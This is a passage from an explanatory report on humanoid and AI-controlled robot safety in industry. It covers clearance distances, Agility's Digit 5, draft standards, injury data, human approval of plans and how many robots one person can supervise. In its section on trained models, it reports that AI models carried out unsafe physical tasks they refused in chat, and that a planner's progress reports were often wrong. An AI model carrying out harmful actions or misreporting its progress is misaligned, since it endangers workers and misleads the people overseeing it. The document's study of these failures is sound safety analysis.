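Most of the extra distance comes from the person's walking. Each additional tenth of a second that the robot needs to settle adds 21 centimetres, of which the person covers 16. These distances assume that people walk. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the first robot needs 2.1 metres instead of 1.4.

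Better sensors can reduce the distance needed between a robot and a person. For a small arm moving at half a metre per second, *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* gives a distance of about 0.8 metres. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that some methods let a robot keep working when a person is about 0.2 metres away. These methods continuously measure the person's position and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops. They depend on the robot stopping quickly, so they help less with a robot that has to balance itself before it can stop.

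### A legged robot in an aisle

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide keeps to one side of a 3-metre warehouse aisle while a person who takes up 0.5 metres walks along the other side. That leaves 1.9 metres between them. A robot that needs 1.4 metres of clearance can pass her without slowing down, but a legged robot that needs 3.7 metres has to stop before they meet and stay still until she is well past.

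If the worker walks straight through, she delays the robot by only a few seconds. But if she is picking goods from a shelf, the robot can't use the aisle within 3.7 metres on either side of her until she leaves. Two or three pickers could keep the robot out of a whole aisle.

Slowing down helps the legged robot less than one might expect. If the first robot halves its speed and brakes just as hard, it stops in half the time and needs 0.9 metres. If the legged robot halves its speed but still takes 1.5 seconds to settle, it needs 3.3 metres. A company that wants to use legged robots in narrow aisles therefore has to find a model that settles faster or keep robots and people apart, for instance by sending robots into an aisle only when no one is there.

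A legged robot also has trouble with monitored standstill, because it keeps moving its joints to balance even when it seems to be standing still. It needs a posture it can hold without these corrections, such as sitting or kneeling.

### Why humanoids have worked behind barriers

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. Later versions carry the controller on board and make a Category 1 stop.

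Agility concluded that even this could not guarantee the safety of people nearby. Digit could not detect people, so every Digit the company has deployed has worked in a workcell.

Workcells take up a lot of room. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own "10-by-20" plexiglass walls (republished in Claims Journal as *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). If those figures are in feet, 150 cells would cover about 2,800 square metres, not counting the space between them. A humanoid in a cell also loses much of the advantage of legs, since it can't walk to wherever the work is. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) describes Digit as suited to picking things up from a line and moving them elsewhere in the same zone.

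### What Digit 5 adds

Agility unveiled the next version, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026 and presented it as a robot for "cooperatively safe" work, the company's term for working in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers. This is closest to speed and separation monitoring, since the robot is supposed to avoid contact, not make contact harmless.

Agility's humanoid robot Digit 5 is designed to detect people, signal with lights and sounds, and then go around a person, stop or sit down, depending on the situation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). An independent onboard safety controller is meant to be able to intervene without a network connection. The software that assigns work to the fleet runs separately, so a fault in it should not disable the safety system.

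Sitting down deals with the balance problem because a seated robot needs less help from its motors to stay upright. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

Corners are difficult for any robot of this kind. If a person first becomes visible 2 metres away, a robot that needs 3.7 metres is already too close, and slowing down beforehand does not solve the problem if it still needs 1.5 seconds to settle. The robot would have to stabilise much faster or know about the person earlier. Agility is working on the second option with the safety company FORT Robotics. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that their plans include sensing beyond the robot's own sensors and a pendant that a manager can use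 to stop a robot.

Digit 5 is also heavy, at 129 kg, almost twice the average for humanoids in the IEEE study group's database. It stands 1.81 metres tall, and Agility designed it to lift 22.7 kg repeatedly. The extra strength makes it more useful but also makes a collision or fall more dangerous. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

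Digit 5 is not yet in general use. In August 2026, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that the first units would reach customers in December. By November, early access was planned for the first half of 2027 and general availability for the end of that year. The logistics company GXO plans to start using the older Digit 4 at two more warehouses in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 once it is available.

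### What Agility still has to prove

In an interview McKinsey published as *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility calls cooperative safety a hard problem but says "we have solved it". MoveTheNeedle.news more cautiously describes cooperative safety as a development objective.

The main open question is how often Digit 5 will fail to detect a person. Its AI-based detection has to work in poor light and when a shelf hides half of someone's body. Agility says evidence for such a system should include measured performance, known causes of failure, and monitoring after deployment to catch a model that gets worse over time. Customers should ask to see this evidence.

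Agility's record so far does not show whether its humanoids can safely share a floor with people. The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but its deployed humanoids worked in workcells, where a missed detection could not have hurt anyone. Even 65,000 hours in open aisles without a dangerous failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the dangerous failure rate was below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 46 times the upper limit for performance level d.

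Demonstrations are even weaker evidence about rare failures. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) makes this point, drawing on Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI. Cass estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in systems for learning from unexpected situations. The estimate deserves some caution because iMerit sells services for building such systems. But the basic argument is sound, since a robot that sits down correctly in 100 demonstrations could still fail to detect one person in 1,000.

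Customers should also ask how long Digit 5 takes to reach a stable position after detecting a person, with a full load and on a slippery floor. That time largely determines how much space the robot needs.

### A standard for robots that balance

Legged robots do not yet have their own international safety standard. ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026, ISO listed it at stage 30.20, meaning the responsible committee had begun consultation on a draft. The standard still needs a wider vote and final approval.

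Development of the standard began in July 2025 and is planned to take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work. The standard would then appear in mid-2028, some months after the planned general release of Digit 5. Early customers will therefore have to judge the robot's safety without it, although they can still use existing standards for parts such as safety controllers.

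The draft covers workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone drives remotely all the time. It also covers only the robot itself. A second part, which ISO has yet to develop, will cover integration. If safety depends on the application, as ISO 10218 now assumes, the second part matters at least as much as the first to someone who works in the aisle.

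Agility helps lead the work on this standard, and other manufacturers and suppliers take part. They know the machines best, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet. The technology is still changing, and Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

China is working on its own rules. In August, the industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December, it began consulting on plans for mandatory national standards, including one on mechanical safety, 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. These are plans to write standards, so they do not yet set requirements for manufacturers.

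### Who gets hurt, and when

Robots kill few people compared with other workplace hazards. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) searched federal records by keyword and identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, or between two and three a year. All workplace accidents killed more than 4,500 people in the United States in each of those years. A later NIOSH study counted only 41 such deaths between 1992 and 2017, so the total depends a good deal on which cases researchers include.

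Injuries are more common but harder to count. Severe-injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022 include 77 robot accidents with 93 injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, and the typical injuries were finger amputations and fractures. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots, and most of the injuries were broken legs and feet. These reports cover only serious cases, and not every US state sends them to OSHA.

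There is no reliable injury rate for cobots because accident reports rarely note whether the robot involved was a cobot, and nobody knows how many hours people spend next to one. Their force limits should make serious injuries less likely, but accident data has not shown this.

According to OSHA's manual on robot safety, many accidents happen outside the robot's normal operation, during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, when a worker may be within its reach. The later NIOSH study found that many of the people who died were struck during maintenance. A 1987 study, however, found that production workers were at greater risk than maintenance workers and programmers.

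Maintenance is dangerous because it removes the protection people have during production. A technician opens the gate, stands where nobody normally stands, and may have to switch off a sensor to find out why it keeps stopping the robot. She may also need to watch the robot while it moves. Separation monitoring in the aisle does not help her. She needs the power locked off when the robot should be still, and a low speed limit and an enabling switch when it has to move.

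Humanoids could require people to approach robots more often. If a robot drops a bin, gets stuck or sits down and can't get up, someone has to go to it. A robot that fails safely but often may therefore expose people to more risk than you would expect from its safety functions.

### Protection without a decision

Of the four methods, only hand guiding requires a person to direct the robot. The other three work in much the same way for a shift engineer as for a visitor looking at her phone, because neither has to understand the robot, notice it or have any authority over it. This is a strength, because a safety system should protect people even when they are tired or distracted.

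A workplace can be safe even though the people in it control very little. A worker can stop a robot by walking up to it or pressing the emergency button, but neither lets her correct it or tell it to leave the aisle to her for the next ten minutes. Her approach may also stop it when she doesn't want it to stop. If every stop reduces output, a manager could tell her to keep out of the robot's way, and she would then be planning her movements around it. She would be no less safe, but where she could work would depend on the robot's schedule.

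## What changes when a robot runs on a trained model

Workers who share a floor with a robot need a fair idea of what it will do next so they can plan around it. If the robot follows a written program, an engineer can find this out by reading the program. Nobody can read the next movement in advance when the robot runs on a trained model, but people can still read, and sometimes approve, several of the steps between the instruction and the movement.

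### Reading the next move

A movement command in an ordinary robot program gives a target point, a speed and the shape of the path, such as a straight line to the fixture at half a metre per second. Where the program branches, for instance when a sensor detects that the parts rack is empty, the condition is written in the code. An engineer can list the branches, run them in a simulator, and then watch the arm perform them at low speed. The arm follows almost exactly the same path on its thousandth cycle as on its first.

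A vision-language-action model contains no such lines, because it learns from examples. An interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes the usual method: somebody teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. The finished model then runs in a cycle:

1. The cameras take new images, and sensors measure the position of each joint.
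2. The model converts the images, the joint positions and the worded instruction into a common numerical format.
3. From these numbers, it calculates the next movements, usually as target positions for the joints or the gripper.
4. An ordinary motor controller moves the joints towards those targets, and the cycle starts again.

Between the second and third steps, the model produces long lists of unlabeled numbers. An engineer can record them but normally can't tell from them that the arm is about to reach left.

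A robot that runs on a trained model usually does much the same thing in much the same situation, so people who work beside it can learn what to expect. But no two camera images are identical, and many models start each movement from random numbers, so repeated attempts differ a little. The differences grow when conditions are unfamiliar. Google DeepMind (2026) lists limited ability on tasks unlike those in training as a known weakness of its model for running on the robot itself. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports on a simulated test in which four general-purpose AI models controlled robots. All four did worse when the testers added noise to the camera images or blocked part of the view. A dusty lens could have the same effect in a factory.

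### What a person can inspect

Suppose a supervisor at the welding fixture gives the loading robot an instruction in words. The table follows that instruction down to the motors.

| Stage | Example | How often it changes | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Load the left-hand brackets and set bent ones aside" | Once a batch | Write it and correct it |
| Plan in words | Pick up a bracket, check it, place it, signal the clamps | Every minute or so | Read it and approve it |
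| Chosen skill | "Place the bracket in the fixture" | Every few seconds | Approve it, if the robot waits |
| Motion | Target positions for every joint | Many times a second | Watch, and stop the robot |
| Safety limits | Top speed, forbidden zones | When an engineer changes the settings | Set and test them beforehand |

The plan and the skill are the best places for human approval, because they are in ordinary words and change slowly enough to read. A robot that waits for approval of its plan is at level 5 of the ten levels of automation. Approving every skill as well would give the supervisor more control, but a new skill starts every five seconds, so she could do nothing else. A sensible compromise is for her to approve the plan for each new batch and any skill that could do damage, such as closing the clamps.

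A person can't approve each update to the robot's motion. GR00T N1 makes 120 updates a second, so a 20-second loading cycle contains 2,400. Checking each for one second would take 40 minutes. A screen could show the robot's planned path, but the model recalculates it from new images, so the preview would cover only a moment.

Approving a plan therefore doesn't settle exactly what the robot will do. A robot can carry out "Place the bracket in the fixture" with thousands of different movements, including one that passes close to a worker's head. The plan may also change after the supervisor has approved it. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind planning model that can work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This avoids pauses, but the plant has to decide whether a revised plan needs new approval.

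A robot's progress reports can also be wrong. When Hansen and Xu tested how well the planner could judge from video which fifth of a task the robot had reached, it was right 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers almost half a metre in that time. A "bracket seated" message on the screen is the model's estimate, and a simple contact sensor in the fixture is better evidence.

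### A planner, a policy and a safety controller

The planner in this design is a large, relatively slow reasoning model that talks with people, breaks the job into steps and checks the results. For each step, it calls a separate, faster model, known as a policy, to move the robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the policy in Google DeepMind's version as a vision-language-action model that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". Together, the planner and policy can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

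Experiments support this division of labour. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. In the test that Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) describes, the general-purpose models followed instructions and understood space better than specialised robot policies, but did worse than the best specialised policy at complex handling such as pouring or opening doors.

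A factory still needs a conventional safety controller underneath both models. It limits speed, force and reach, and cuts the power if the robot exceeds those limits, whichever model generated the command.

A supervisor with no training in robotics can understand the planner's output, but engineers cannot certify the planner to a performance level. They cannot certify the policy either, and its output is unreadable. They can certify the safety controller, and a supervisor can understand its rules, but those rules don't cover the job. The controller would not stop a robot from repeatedly loading the wrong bracket if the robot moved slowly enough.

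Hansen and Xu report that Google DeepMind's planner also stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. This is a useful extra precaution, but a plant shouldn't count it as a protective stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same function in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes customers responsible for using the models safely.

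### Tests of judgement about harm

Some dangers depend on what objects are and what is happening around them, and have little to do with speed or distance. A safety controller can hold an arm to 250 millimetres per second, but it can't distinguish a bracket from a can of compressed air, so it would let the arm place either on a hot plate. Developers call a model's ability to recognise such dangers "semantic safety". Google DeepMind treats it as one of three kinds of protection, along with physical and operational safeguards, and accepts that none is perfect.

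Google DeepMind tests its planner on a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is the most valuable of these for human control, because it brings a person in when the model is most likely to be wrong. Google DeepMind reports that its newest planner is its safest so far on tests of how well it follows safety constraints and detects people. These are the developer's own results, and a better score than the previous model's doesn't show that the planner is safe enough for a particular factory.

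Independent researchers have found large differences between models. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models as planners for humanoids that work with people, using five safety rules drawn from ISO standards. Over 40 sessions, the minimum level of safety depended on the model family. The researchers have completed only the text part of the evaluation and a preliminary repeat in simulation. All five rules are numerical thresholds, and the researchers postponed rules that require more understanding, such as not handing someone a tool blade first.

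The RoboHarm benchmark compares what a model does in conversation with what it does when controlling a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading general-purpose models on five unsafe tasks, most of which sound mundane, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. In one part of the test, the models received each request as text. In others, they controlled a two-armed robot, first in simulation and then, for six of the models, in the real world.

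| How the model received the task | Share of trials refused |
|---|---|
| Request in text | 73% |
| Writing code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moving the grippers of a simulated robot | 19% |
| Moving the grippers of a real robot (612 trials) | 18% |
| Moving the joints of a real robot (252 trials) | 41% |

Every model refused less often when it controlled the simulated robot than when it answered in text. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every request in text but none when it controlled the real robot. Refusal rates in simulation stayed about as low when the researchers told the models what the objects were.

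Each task had only one wording, and a factory would not normally let a general-purpose model move an arm directly. Even so, a plant shouldn't treat a model's sensible answers in conversation as evidence of how it will act. Workers may give a hazardous instruction by accident, for instance if they haven't noticed a pressurised can among the parts. The surest protection is to keep such objects out of the robot's reach.

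### What the models can do so far

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models attempted ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with different lighting and layout.

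OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the most successes, with 61 in 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Results varied widely by task. In every navigation attempt, the model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

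The conveyor task is the closest to factory work. Ten successes in ten attempts is impressive, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Factories need far greater reliability. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

Progress is fast, however. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index, in which general-purpose language models now rank first and second. The leading model's odds of outscoring an older reference model doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. On real robots, the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark, and each completed task takes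 about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that another year at the recent pace would raise this to nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. This assumes that the recent pace will continue, though it is based on only three months of results.

These language models control a robot by writing code, which could make the robot easier to inspect, because an engineer can read the code before it runs and keep a version that works. But if a model writes new code for each situation while the robot waits, the engineer will be as short of time as with any other approval.

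A broader survey found that robot models fell far short of industrial requirements. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, drew up 149 criteria from the literature on industrial robotics and applied them to 324 models that can handle objects. The best, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 criteria. Developers had mostly worked on making robots flexible. About three quarters of the models met at least one criterion for adaptability, but only 11 (3.4%) met even one for safety and compliance.

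Kube and colleagues, two of whom work at Siemens, used a language model to assess the published papers for their survey, so a capability that a paper didn't mention counted as missing. In a comparison with an expert's assessment of three of the papers, the language model missed 23% of the criteria that the expert considered fulfilled. The survey also predates the models that led the November tests. Even if the true scores were twice as high, the best model would still fail about three quarters of the criteria. A complete installation can do better than its model because a conventional safety controller supplies much of what the model lacks.

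### What an update changes

When an engineer edits a written program, she can compare the two versions, find the changed lines and test what they affect. Further training changes numbers throughout a model, and she can't tell from comparing the old and new versions which tasks the robot will now do differently. A robot that a plant approved on Monday may therefore behave differently on Tuesday after further training, even with the same arm, parts and instruction. *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust* (Bouvier, 2026) lists this among the new difficulties for safety validation.

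New versions of these models come quickly. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 and its successor 103 days later, on 10 November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). According to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026), the laboratory designed the new model to be more dexterous and reliable and to learn faster. But a model that is better on average can still be worse at the task a plant uses it for.

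Whether a plant can test each version of the model depends on how reliable the model has to be. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot drops fewer than one bracket in 1,000 takes about 3,000 loads without a drop, which one robot can do in 17 hours at 20 seconds a load. But proving a model reliable enough for a stop function would take 1,000 robots four months, and the version they were testing could be replaced before they finished. This is one more reason to keep safety functions in a separate controller.

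A model update can undermine an earlier safety assessment even if the separate safety controller stays the same. If a new version of the balance model takes 0.2 seconds longer to settle the legged robot in the aisle into a stable position, the robot needs another 42 centimetres of clearance. A plant should therefore measure the settling time again after every update to the balance software.

Updates also make robots more likely to fail at the same time. Gearboxes wear out at different times, so a supervisor normally deals with one broken robot while the others keep working. If forty robots receive the same model overnight and it misjudges brackets under the hall's new lamps, all forty may start dropping them in the same shift. The fault could affect different types of machine. *Gemini Robotics Released One Policy From Feet to Fingertips* reports that a single version of Gemini Robotics 2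 controls a humanoid with either of two kinds of hand, as well as a two-armed robot with a simple gripper.

Engineers can use the same mechanism to distribute repairs. Once they have corrected a fault, perhaps by training the model on cases where people had to intervene, every robot can have the correction by the next morning. A plant that refused all updates would therefore keep its known faults.

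Introducing updates gradually is sensible. A plant can fix the version it uses, try a new one on a single robot in a workcell, and keep the old one ready in case it has to switch back. This is easier if the model runs on the robot or on the plant's own computers than if the supplier runs it elsewhere and can replace it at any time. Simulated tests can find some problems earlier. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tests the team's robot models in scenes created by a video-generating model. Such tests cost little, but they can miss whatever the video model gets wrong about the real world, so the workcell trial is still necessary.

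### Directing a robot in plain language

Changing a robot program usually takes a specialist, so a worker who sees a better way to load a part has to ask for the change and wait. With a vision-language-action model, she may be able to make the change herself. Parada gives the example of telling a humanoid to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelves. When an instruction is not enough, demonstrations can help. Google DeepMind's smaller model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

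Workers often know things about a job that the model has not learned. In one trial that 华尔街见闻 describes, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After the testers added a hint to hold it by the handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both arms. Someone who has loaded brackets for ten years could give many such hints. Kube and colleagues also point to research in which people verbally correct a robot's path as it moves, and to systems that ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous.

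A worker who sees a robot putting parts in the wrong bin can now tell it which bin to use, where before she could only press the emergency stop. She has more influence over the robot's work, although the engineer knows less about exactly how it will move.

Words are less exact than coordinates, however. "A little closer to the edge" could mean 5 millimetres or 50, and a robot may follow even a clear instruction incorrectly. Plants can reduce the risk by giving workers a set of instructions that engineers have tested, and by having the robot try any new one at low speed with nobody within reach. For a job that stays the same for years, such as spot-welding one car body, plain-language instruction adds little, and a written program is easier to check.

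## How robots get human help, and how many one person can supervise

A robot that can follow plain-language instructions still drops parts and gets stuck, and then a person has to help it. An intervention is any time a person must pause, reset, correct or take over a robot. How often robots need interventions and how long each one takes determine how many robots one person can supervise, and therefore how much attention each robot gets.

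### Three ways to help a robot

An *attendant* works on site and walks to the robot. She can pick up a dropped bracket, free a jammed gripper or get a fallen robot back on its feet, all of which are hard or impossible to do remotely. She may spend much of her time reaching the robot, stopping it and opening the workcell before she can touch anything.

In *teleoperation*, an operator drives the robot directly, usually with hand controllers and a view from its cameras. This can solve problems that are new to the robot's model, because the person supplies the skill. But it takes almost all of the operator's attention (Edwards, 2026, *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*), so every robot needs its own person for as long as the problem lasts. The Canadian company Sanctuary AI ran its Phoenix robot mainly this way in a pilot at the car-parts maker Magna, according to the *Humanoid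 Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, a list of deployments from New Market Pitch, which sells market reports. Delay also limits teleoperation. If the picture and the command together take 0.3 seconds, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres before a correction reaches it.

In *remote assistance*, a person answers a robot's question or chooses an option from a distance, and the robot acts on the response. For example, the robot sends a picture of two tangled brackets and asks which one to grip. The answer may take only a few seconds, so one person can help many robots. Remote assistance works only if the robot can present its problem clearly and do what the person chooses.

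A plant can combine all three. A remote assistant answers simple questions, takes over the controls when an answer isn't enough, and sends an attendant when someone has to fix the problem by hand.

### One exception from start to finish

Suppose the humanoid at the welding fixture sets down a bracket that catches on a locating pin and stays crooked. A well-designed system might deal with it like this:

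1. A contact sensor in the fixture doesn't register the bracket, so the line's controller keeps the clamps open.
2. The robot grips the bracket again and makes a second attempt, which also fails.
3. The robot moves its hands out of the fixture, stops in a stable posture and sends a request for help. The request contains camera images, a record of both attempts, and options such as "try again" and "set the bracket aside".
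4. A remote assistant opens the request, sees that the bracket is bent, and chooses "set aside".
5. The robot puts the bracket in the reject bin while she watches.
6. She checks that the fixture is empty and lets the robot continue. The system stores the images and her choice as a training example.

The weakest point is detecting that the robot needs help. Without the contact sensor, the model might wrongly classify the bracket as seated, and the robot would not request help. Even a planner that requests help when its confidence is low can have high confidence in a wrong answer and send no request.

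If the connection drops while the robot is waiting for an answer, the work is delayed but there is little added danger, because the robot is already standing still. After a set period, perhaps 30 seconds, the robot should light a warning lamp or call an attendant over the plant's own network. It should not act on its own best guess, because it asked for help when that guess was unreliable. Acting after a time limit would also put the robot at level 6 on the scale of automation, where the machine goes ahead unless a human vetoes the action in time.

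Losing the connection during teleoperation is more dangerous because the robot may be moving. The operator's controls should send the robot a message at short intervals, and if one doesn't arrive, the robot should slow down and hold a stable posture. If it kept repeating the last command, a hand moving at half a metre per second would travel a metre in two seconds. A legged robot has to keep balancing by itself throughout. When the connection returns, the robot should discard any old commands and wait for the operator to take over again, since someone may have stepped in front of it.

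Nguyen and colleagues explain that when two humanoids carry a load together, a delay that would only interrupt a wheeled robot can put them out of step. The humanoids then push and pull on each other through the load, which threatens their balance. Each needs a way to stop safely without a signal from its partner.

### What companies have reported

Companies publish success rates, running hours and numbers of parts moved, but rarely how often a person had to step in.

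The two Figure 02 robots at BMW worked ten-hour shifts. The manufacturer's own account, Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, reports results of more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts. It also lists three targets for the robot: to finish each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading; to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift; and to complete each shift without anyone pausing or resetting it.

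Figure doesn't say whether the robots met any of these targets, and Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) notes that the company shared no data on this. New Market Pitch still lists accuracy of over 99% as an achievement. No count of interventions seems to be public, but Figure writes that "every intervention logged" helped shape its next robot, which suggests there were some.

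At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that is roughly one cycle every 150 seconds, much slower than one every 84 seconds. The running time may include tests and waits for the line, so the totals don't show whether the robots kept up. BMW has since tried Figure's robots on another task at the plant, moving components from containers into trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quotes BMW's logistics vice president, Ulrich Wieland, as saying in August 2026 that "they're still slower than humans".

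According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the figure of 100,000 bins for Agility's Digit comes from GXO, the customer, and the figure of 65,000 operating hours comes from Agility. Neither figure comes with a count of human interventions.

Staffing is clearer at the bearing maker Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, where Digit carries 11-kilogram baskets of components from a stamping press in two four-hour shifts a day. New Market Pitch, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an Agility contractor supervises the robot on site, a ratio of one person to one robot. This ratio doesn't show how often Digit needed the contractor's help, and the contractor may have been there partly to collect experience for Agility.

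In Xiaomi's car factory, robots took self-tapping nuts from a feeder and placed them in a tightening fixture. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in March that, by the company's figures, they had a 90.2% success rate over three hours of continuous autonomous operation, at the line's pace of one cycle every 76 seconds. One station completes 142 cycles in that time, so about 14 would have failed. In TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*, Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, described the result as two robots completing about 90% of the work assigned to them. A robot could miss 10% of its work by dropping nuts or by falling behind, and these problems need different kinds of help.

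By July, Xiaomi put the success rate at 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The rate was 90% for two newer tasks, sorting side panels for centre consoles and folding parts bins. Xiaomi gave no cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts for the 98% figure, according to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*.

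The most recent result comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik and running Gemini Robotics 2.5, picked loose metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers. Google DeepMind announced a success rate of 96% in November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that the company did not disclose the length of the task, the number of trials or the pace of the line. If 96% is the rate for single brackets, a container of ten would be sorted without error only about two thirds of the time.

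Siemens tested HMND 01, a robot from the British company Humanoid, in its own logistics operations. Siemens reports 60 bin moves an hour, more than eight hours of uptime, and success rates above 90%.

| Site and robot | Reported figure | Who reported it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, Figure 02 | 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | Figure, the manufacturer | Interventions, accuracy, actual cycle time |
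| GXO, Digit | 100,000 bins | GXO, the customer | Interventions, success rate |
| Schaeffler, Digit | One contractor on site | The Wall Street Journal, cited by New Market Pitch | How often the robot needed help |
| Xiaomi, March 2026 | 90.2% over three hours, 76-second cycle | Xiaomi, manufacturer and user | Interventions |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | 98% | Xiaomi | Interventions, cycle time, number of parts |
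| Mercedes-Benz, Apollo 2 | 96% | Google DeepMind, the model's developer | Interventions, trials, duration, pace |
| Siemens, HMND 01 | Above 90%, 60 moves an hour | Siemens, the user | Interventions |

### From success rates to workload

A success rate can be turned into a workload if the cycle time is known:

failures per hour = (3,600 / cycle time in seconds) × (1 − success rate).

A robot with an 84-second cycle makes about 43 attempts an hour. At exactly 99% success, it fails 0.43 times an hour, or roughly four times in a ten-hour shift. A robot with Xiaomi's March figures, a 76-second cycle and 90.2% success, fails 4.6 times an hour, or about once every 13 minutes.

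These calculations assume that every failure needs a person, which is often too pessimistic. A robot that drops a nut and picks it up again needs no help. A robot that only just reached Figure's 99% target would misload about four cycles a shift, but Figure also wanted no interventions, so the robot or the line would have to handle those failures without human help. By Xiaomi's numbers, human workers also get about one nut in a hundred wrong, but they can usually notice and fix the mistake themselves.

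A success rate can also understate the workload for people, because it leaves out hardware breakdowns and the time a robot spends stuck between tasks. Both require human help, however accurately the robot places parts. At BMW, the Figure 02's most common hardware failure was in its forearm.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on how much of a person's attention each robot takes. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works well with nobody attending to it. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it working well again. Each robot therefore takes up this share of her time:

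interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time).

One divided by this share is the number of robots she can serve:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

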